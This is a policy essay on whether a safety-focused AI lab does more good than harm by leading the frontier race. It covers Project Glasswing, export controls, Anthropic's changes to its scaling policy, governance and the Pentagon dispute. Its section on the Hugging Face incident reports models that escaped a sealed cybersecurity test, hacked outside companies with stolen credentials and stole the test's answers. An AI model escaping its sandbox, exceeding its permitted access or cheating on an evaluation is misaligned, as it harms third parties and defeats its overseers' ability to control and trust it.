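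Another objection is that Anthropic, a private company, decided who would receive protection first. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) accepted the restriction, and Anthropic's preference for software that many people depend on is easy to defend. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and its 200 or so partners are at most 0.2% of them. An organisation left out has nobody to appeal to. In Karnofsky's plan, a neutral agency could make some of these decisions, but waiting for such an agency would have used up much of the lead.

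Defending against attackers also does little to stop a rival from losing control of its own model. A model working inside the rival's company may already have permission to write code and use the servers, so it might not need to exploit any flaw. Fixing flaws in systems outside the company could make it harder for the model to spread, which would have helped in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, but it would not stop the model from persuading people to help it or designing a biological weapon. Defences against disease need trials, factories and distribution, so a few months' warning helps less there than in software.

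The benefit therefore depends on how much of the danger involves software flaws. Suppose that half of each careless lab's 20% risk involves such flaws, and that repairs prevent half of that part. Each careless lab's risk then falls to 15%, and the total for two careless labs and one careful one falls from 39.2% to about 31%, compared with 36% without the careful lab. If only a tenth of the danger involves software flaws, repairs that prevent half of that part lower the total to about 38%, and the careful lab still adds more risk than it removes.

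## Would money or political influence do the same work without a lead?

Project Glasswing relied on a model that was ahead of its rivals, but also on up to $100 million of free use and on good relations with the organisations that maintain important software. A lab close behind the leader could have offered the money and made the contacts. If money and influence account for most of what such a project achieves, a careful lab could avoid much of the danger of trying to get ahead.

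Karnofsky separated these benefits in 2023, when he disclosed that his wife, Anthropic's president, owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He imagined a lab that was only moderately competitive on capabilities but much more concerned about alignment than its peers. Such a lab could:

- make a lot of money and spend it on alignment, standards and monitoring
- work out good practices in governance and security, which other labs would find easier to copy than to invent
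- give people who worry about alignment the experience and credibility to be influential later, at other companies or in government.

Unlike money or political influence, a lead of several months would give the lab AI systems of roughly human ability before anyone else had them. The lab could use them to do a huge amount of alignment research in the meantime. If the systems weren't good enough for that, the lab could use them to study the danger and demonstrate it convincingly.

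Karnofsky also thought that a careful lab need not speed up the field much, because it could make big profits without releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had already released. But he called helping AI labs the trickiest item on his list of ways to reduce the risk, and the one with the greatest potential for harm.

### Selling without being first

A company's revenue depends on how many customers it has, how much they use its models and what it charges. The quality of its best model affects all three, but so do speed, reliability and the work of the sales team. Suppose the best model on the market saves a business $100 on some task and costs $40 to use, while the second-best saves $95 and costs $30. The business comes out $60 ahead with the best model and $65 ahead with the second-best, so it buys the second-best.

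The top American companies' models are close enough for this to happen often. Rank matters more for difficult work, where a slightly weaker model may fail completely. Customers with such work often pay the most.

Karnofsky's restriction applies to releases, so a lab could follow it and still have a lead by selling models that match its rivals' and keeping a better one for safety research. But the lab would earn nothing directly from its best model, which may have been extremely expensive to train, and would still have to prevent that model from causing harm inside the company.

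### What money can buy

According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which at a $2 trillion valuation would be $16 billion for a founder who owns 1% of the company.

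The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged may not all fund AI safety, because the founders may prefer other causes. It also takes time to sell shares and spend the proceeds well, so if very powerful AI arrives within two years, much of the money may come too late to affect how companies build it. The value of the shares also depends on how well Anthropic does, so a slowdown that hurt the company would leave less money for AI safety.

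People can get rich from AI without running an AI company. Someone who expected the boom could have bought shares in a chip manufacturer and donated the gains. This investor would also have put some money into the industry, but wouldn't have trained a dangerous model or recruited researchers to build one.

Money can pay for researchers, computing power, outside evaluations and tools for checking agreements. It is less useful when it funds work that companies would have done anyway. If donors give $100 million for research that makes models more reliable, and AI companies respond by cutting their own spending on it by $80 million, total spending rises by only $20 million. Donors can avoid much of this problem by funding work with little commercial value, such as ways to verify a treaty.

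Donors can also pay for political campaigns, but companies can respond with their own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of having long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. However, OpenAI supports a federal bill that would require outside evaluators.

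Safety campaigners are unlikely to outspend companies worth more than a trillion dollars. They may not need to, because each extra dollar of lobbying probably achieves less than the one before, and many people distrust technology companies. Money is also more effective when something has just alarmed politicians and a campaign group already has a bill ready.

A careful lab can't buy the right to stop another company from deploying a model, however much it earns. It can offer to pay a rival to hold back, which is expensive and may break antitrust law, or it can try to persuade a government to intervene.

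### A government that can say no

Governments can lawfully stop a deployment through legislation, licences or export controls. In the summer of 2026 the US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The US government used export controls in June to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Officials also decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

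OpenAI's delay is the kind of result a careful lab might want from a lead, and Anthropic's lead probably contributed to it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the government's new role as gatekeeper to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed how well Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. But OpenAI had a model with much of the same ability within weeks, so a similar alarm would probably have followed soon even without Anthropic's lead. Anthropic also had no control over how the government used this role, and Anthropic's own models were suspended before OpenAI's were delayed.

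The Trump administration was reluctant to go much further. In June the president signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to their models. The government gets access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

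Fortune reported that Trump had cancelled the signing of the earlier version because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China. He treated the lead as something that precautions might endanger, although in theory a lead gives its holder time to take them.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI had hacked other companies. Two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased research model, were taking a cybersecurity test inside what was meant to be a sealed environment.

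Nolan reports that the models broke out of the test environment and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and steal the answers to the test. Axios reports that they also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself and reported it to the police. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own test until days later. It has since deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it.

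The incident changed some influential people's minds. Altman, a leading advocate of faster AI development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Mowshowitz had opposed forcing labs to slow down for the sake of it, but afterwards he thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt to fix severe alignment problems.

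An accident therefore led to a pause in training at OpenAI, which no careful competitor had brought about. The accident required a very capable model, but that model didn't have to come from the safest lab or one with a large lead. Internal safety warnings had less effect than the damage did. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the models began hacking other companies.

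The incident did more to change the minds of people who build AI than to change the administration's policy. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios says people heralded as a "generational leap". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

Some people in AI safety conclude from this that if visible failures lead to government action, safety work that prevents only small failures may delay that action without preventing a large one. This possibility supports funding work on the most serious risks and having policies ready for the next incident. It is a poor reason for a lab to be less careful, because nobody can ensure that the next accident will be small enough to learn from.

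### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a joint statement asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

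The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count from the evening of 28 July, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
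| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the statement as OpenAI's. This supports Karnofsky's idea that a careful lab can gather people who worry about alignment and give them credibility. But without Anthropic's staff, the statement would still have had more than 600 signatories, including some of the most senior scientists at rival labs. Those people have influence because of where they work, which doesn't require their employers to be the most careful labs.

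In August, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI's management would probably find this harder to dismiss from him than from a competitor.

The statement's effect came mostly from joint action because, as it says, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A leader that asks for restraint can seem to be protecting its position, and a company in second place can seem to want the leader to wait. Both suspicions are weaker when employees of all the main competitors ask for the same thing.

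The timing suggests that the Hugging Face incident helped, but the idea was older. On 4 June Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Anthropic had this evidence because it was near the front, though OpenAI and Google could presumably have published something similar.

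Such broad support required vague wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that hack companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign.

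### The White House accord

Two months later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the government but not the one their employees had asked for. The one-page document, which Trump described as morally binding, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards.

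Basu sums up the text's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so a stricter system remains possible.

On 3 December, the government and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. Besides the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, Stan reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The task force overseeing this work must also reconcile what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

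A capability lead explains little about the accord. Meta signed although it isn't among the leading developers, and Nvidia signed although its importance comes from selling chips. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, which suggests that those failures created the demand for it. Signing together then made the accord easier to accept, because no signatory had to take on the new duties alone.

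It is less clear that a careful lab was necessary. Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators may have helped get them into the accord, which would fit the idea of a race to the top. But several states were already considering mandatory audits, and the administration had its own reasons to offer something milder.

### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is a harder test of one lab's influence. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

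| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
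| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rules for the department |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider |

Most of the dates up to March come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on the appeals court's opinion. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two courts reached different results because the department used two separate legal powers.

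San Francisco judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model (Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but the Pentagon could not use the contract dispute to order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

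The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority thought the model's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

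The dispute was still going on in late November. Morse (2026) expected the full appeals court to rehear the case, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic argues that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

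Anthropic kept its restrictions, but this didn't stop the government from getting AI without them from another company. OpenAI announced its deal with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal did the department little harm because such a close substitute was available.

A large lead would have given Anthropic more bargaining power, since the department would have had no equally good alternative. But it might also have made the government more determined to force Anthropic to cooperate. The appeals court's majority already worried about relying on a supplier that could restrict what the military did, and would have worried more if no other supplier had a comparable model.

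Money was more useful than rank in this dispute. A company with many other customers can give up a $200 million contract and pay for two court cases, while a start-up that depended on the contract might have had to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic eventually wins, the precedent could protect any AI company that refuses a government demand, including those far behind the leading labs.

The conflict didn't end Anthropic's access to the government either. Amodei signed the accord in September even though he was at odds with much of the administration. The White House had reason to include a company with some of the most capable models, whatever it thought of the company's politics.

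### First, near the front or outside

Supporters of a careful lab can reply, mostly correctly, that its money and political access come largely from being at the front. Investors wouldn't value Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars if its models were two years behind, and the White House would have had less reason to invite it. But this is a clearer argument for staying near the front than for being first, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have money and access, and at most one of them can lead at any time.

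People outside the labs have some influence too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research speed, and state legislators have proposed mandatory audits. None of them needs to train a frontier model to do this, and they have less to gain from a rule that favours one company. Their main weakness is that they depend on the labs for access to unreleased models, which the labs can refuse.

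A lab near the front also has early knowledge of what the newest models can do, employees whom other researchers respect, and revenue. It can show that a precaution is practical by adopting it. But it trains dangerous systems of its own and adds to the pressure on its rivals.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much more influence a careful lab needs than outside campaigners to be worth founding. With two careless labs and no careful one, the total risk is 36%. If campaigners have a 10% chance of persuading the government to stop both labs, the total falls to 32.4%. Suppose the same people instead found a careful lab, which adds a 5% risk of its own, deploys first and, if all goes well, then asks the government to stop the others. It needs about a 20% chance of succeeding to reach the same 32.4%.

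If the campaigners' chance is 2%, the lab needs about 11.5%. In both cases, founding a lab must raise the chance of government action by roughly ten percentage points to offset the danger of the lab's own system. This calculation leaves out any extra haste by rivals, which would raise the requirement, and any other good the lab does, which would lower it.

Moving from near the front to first place gives a lab a few months in which nobody else has an equally capable model. It can use that time to pause, to give defenders a head start or to warn the government about a new danger before anyone else can. The lab can begin a pause or a head start as soon as it decides to, but a warning is useful only if officials act in time. In 2026, a one-page voluntary accord came two months after the employees' statement, and its first deadline, for hiring auditors, came three months later. Those five months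 are longer than most measured gaps between the top American companies.

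## Does a safety-focused lab speed up the race, and does it stay careful?

A careful lab gains money and influence by being near the front of the race. These make the world safer only if the lab prevents more harm than it causes by speeding up its rivals, and if it stays careful when precautions become expensive.

### How a careful newcomer speeds up the field

A new lab can speed up its rivals by showing them what works. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which lets a model write and run software on a programmer's computer. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. Start-ups were already selling coding agents, so OpenAI and Google might have built these tools anyway, but Anthropic's success gave them a reason to hurry.

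A new lab also attracts money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Without Anthropic, some of that money would have gone to OpenAI or Google, and some would never have reached the AI industry. The effect on rivals is mixed, because they can't use the chips Anthropic buys, at least until manufacturers expand production.

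The best-documented case of a safety-focused lab speeding up the race is from 2022. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude that spring and held it back for safety research, but OpenAI still hurried to release ChatGPT because Altman had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

Gaining a larger lead can also do more harm, because it can mean that a dangerous capability exists sooner. Suppose that without the careful lab, its rivals would build such a capability in January 2028. The careful lab builds it in July 2027 and doesn't affect the rivals' pace. Its six-month lead means that the capability exists six months earlier than it otherwise would. If the lab then pauses for six months, the pause only offsets this speed-up, but the lab gains six months to study a dangerous model, which may be worth a lot.

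Suppose the rivals hurry in response and arrive in October 2027. The lead is then only three months, and the world has lost another three months that the leader can't restore by pausing.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it could avoid this problem. In March 2023 the company wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also said it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

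The stronger version of this policy comes from private conversations. Gwern has written that in October 2022 Amodei said Anthropic would build frontier models for its own safety research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he had understood the policy similarly. The company's 2023 statement was vaguer and contained no promise never to release the best model.

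In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported higher scores than OpenAI's GPT-4 on common benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June and beat the best public models on many tests. According to one later account, the policy ended with that release.

People who joined or funded Anthropic because of a private assurance have a fair complaint. Outsiders have a weaker one, because Anthropic had not published a commitment they could hold it to.

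### Would others have got there anyway?

OpenAI and DeepMind were competing before Anthropic existed, and Meta, Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies have since joined them. If all these companies were already going as fast as they could, one more would make little difference. In June 2024 Mowshowitz thought it implausible that Anthropic had not intensified the race at all, but reasonably plausible that it had done so only a little. He found a small effect more plausible as the number of competitors grew.

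The record of Mythos Preview supports him up to a point. OpenAI matched much of the model's hacking ability within weeks, so if OpenAI would have kept the same schedule without Anthropic, Anthropic brought that ability forward by a few weeks at most. But five years of competing with Anthropic for researchers, customers and investors may have changed OpenAI's whole schedule, and comparing release dates can't show whether it did.

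Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Internal records.** Emails or plans could show whether rivals moved release dates or raised budgets because of Anthropic. The ChatGPT story is evidence of this kind, although it concerns a product built on technology that OpenAI already had.
- **Investors' choices.** If investors in Anthropic would otherwise have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic mostly redirected money. If they would have invested outside AI, it added to the total.
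- **Rivals' behaviour when Anthropic slows down.** Companies that were hurrying because of Anthropic should ease off when it falls behind or pauses.

Anthropic's delay until January is a small test of the last of these, but it is probably too short to be informative, since companies plan large training runs many months ahead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, but that doesn't settle much either, because a company may race harder to exploit a rival's weakness.

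The evidence is consistent with safety-focused labs speeding up the race somewhat, most clearly in 2022, when there were fewer serious competitors. Nobody has a good estimate of the effect in months. In the earlier three-lab calculation, a small increase in each rival's risk could cancel modest leverage, so this uncertainty is a weakness in the case for leading.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI has the longest record of promising to be careful. In July 2023 it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control superintelligent AI. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the company had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share.

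OpenAI closed a team that advised on readiness for AGI in October 2024 and its mission alignment team in February 2026. Some of the staff moved to other jobs in the company, so we can't judge from the closures how much safety research OpenAI does. The promise of computing power is a better test because it included a specific figure.

OpenAI's corporate structure also changed. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In December 2024 it proposed ending the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who helped to keep this safeguard. The restructuring completed that October removed the caps and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the company. The non-profit still appoints the directors, and its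 safety committee can stop a release.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outpaced its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In a 2024 revision, Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

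Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. The old policy required Anthropic to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The new one lists measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors, and separately lists more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the more demanding measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

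One measure that moved to the industry list is security strong enough to resist very well-resourced attackers, including many states. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection. The revision also introduced regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, and public safety goals that the company will grade itself against.

In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. The policy adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions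 to avoid slowing development*.

This is Karnofsky's inaction risk applied as company policy. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead and had no comparable framework. A promise to pause regardless of competitors is mostly useful when competitors don't pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless.

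A defender can reply that Anthropic always said it would revise the policy as it learned more. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, accepts this but argues that it doesn't cover this change. The commenter reports that none of the Anthropic employees they talked to had said the commitment depended on other companies adopting a similar one.

The timing makes the change look worse, because Anthropic's staff first got access to a version of Mythos Preview on the same day. The company dropped the commitment just as it was becoming more likely to matter, though this doesn't prove that it changed its rules to accommodate the model.

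### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December. It contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
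| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment is a promise that Anthropic will use up its lead, and it would make Anthropic's leadership valuable in the way supporters of Plan C hope. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably helped double the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely.

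On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document from the day before, in which the company judged that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the statement to investors is about the direction of Anthropic's research.

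The second condition is much harder to meet. OpenAI and Google are weeks or a few months behind, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that nobody else will soon build such a model. The commitment about careful competitors also doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. Under the policy, Anthropic therefore makes no firm promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that worried its founders. It says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

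### The restraint that Anthropic points to

Broken or weakened promises are evidence about a company's character, and so are voluntary sacrifices. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He can point to the delayed release of the first Claude, the restrictions on military use that lost Anthropic its standing with the Pentagon, and the limited release of Mythos Preview.

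Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October 2026 filing that the company would bring in embedded evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. In November, however, Anthropic delayed pretraining on its own. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up.

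Anthropic has also kept some of the softer promises that replaced its old ones. In February it set a goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, at least as effective as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. It met the goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching.

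These actions make it hard to argue that Anthropic's caution is only marketing. But the company's managers chose each one at the time, with losses they were willing to accept, and could have chosen otherwise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

### Why careful leaders are hard to keep

Part of the difficulty would remain even if every manager were sincere and never changed their mind, because of a selection effect. A lab that takes more precautions than its rivals tends to fall behind, so the lab in front tends to be one that took fewer.

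Suppose a careful lab is three months ahead and puts a fifth of its effort into precautions that an equally able rival skips. In a year it makes 9.6 months of progress while the rival makes 12, so its lead shrinks by 2.4 months a year and is gone after 15 months. To stay ahead, it must be 25% more productive than the rival or cut its precautions. Without that extra productivity, a careless company ends up leading, either because the rival overtakes the lab or because the lab becomes careless to stay ahead.

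Precautions can pay for themselves if they attract better researchers or make products more reliable. Anthropic rose to the front while spending heavily on safety, which suggests that some precautions have done so. But this shows only that the precautions taken so far were affordable. More expensive ones, such as leaving a finished model unused for a year, have no obvious commercial return.

Selection also happens inside a company, because staff who want to go more slowly may resign, leaving fewer people to argue for caution. Those who stay own shares and have colleagues to keep employed, which gives them reasons not to slow down. A company that has promised to buy $800 billion of computing power also needs so many customers that it would struggle to pause for long.

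Anthropic's plans show the competitive pressure on a safety-focused lab. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in its October filing is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Five weeks later Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a law with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the law binds everyone, but until then Anthropic has a competitive reason to pursue what Amodei wants to restrict.

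### Who can overrule the managers?

Anthropic's main structural safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company proposes the following division of power after its shares are listed:

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
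| The seven founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Strategic partners, mainly through non-voting shares | Almost nothing |

Anthropic's dual-class share structure protects managers from investors who want faster profits. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together the founders own roughly a tenth of the company, which would fall to about 2% after they gave away the 80% they have pledged. They would still have 50.1% of the general vote, which ends only when fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Investors are therefore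 unlikely to force Anthropic to be less careful, but they also couldn't force it to be more careful.

That job falls to the Trust. Its directors could dismiss a reckless chief executive. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in 2023, a move investors did not welcome, and had to take him back within days. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The board must consult the Trust before approving changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but doesn't need its approval.

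Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that the Trust's appointees first outnumbered Anthropic's other directors in April 2026, two months after the company dropped its commitment to pause. By 7 October one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, so three of the six directors were its appointees, and Amodei could break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement before the listing.

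The four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. If so, the employees could decide the outcome of a serious conflict between the founders and the Trust. Nearly a tenth of employees signed the statement on pacing in July, but many will have much of their wealth in Anthropic's shares.

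### What outsiders can check

The agreement that governs the Trust wasn't public when loops examined the Trust, so outsiders had to guess how shareholders might dissolve it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque but reports that it can stop company decisions.

Outsiders can examine the company's safety decisions somewhat better. Anthropic gives external reviewers nearly unredacted risk reports. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, as long as they don't reveal confidential information, and comment on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Since April, the Trust has been able to request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

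In August Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times, a result Zinner cites. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

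A week before that date, Anthropic had revised the threshold to make clear that a constant or slowing pace of progress wouldn't count, even if AI tools made that pace dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic says the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is reasonable. Still, Anthropic decides what the threshold means, even though the threshold is supposed to restrain Anthropic.

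By November outsiders had less evidence to judge by. Anthropic based its new determination on forecasts, and it had redacted forecasts of future models from METR's wider assessment. Zinner found no announcement of the determination apart from the filing. The filing may be the better check, because American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration in its development only after it had happened, and a company that notices an acceleration that late can't slow down in time.

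### Should a careful lab shut down?

Some critics think no structure will keep a frontier lab careful enough, and that one such lab should close. The lab would announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that it doesn't know how to make the technology safe, and that it refuses to build it.

Shutting down goes further than letting a rival overtake, but relies on the same hope that people will believe a company that gives up so much. Several labs have said they would prefer to go slower but can't because others won't. A shutdown would be evidence that one of them meant it, and might make an agreement among the rest look possible. Supporters concede that it probably wouldn't produce good regulation by itself, but argue that it is still a better bet than racing with some safety research on the side.

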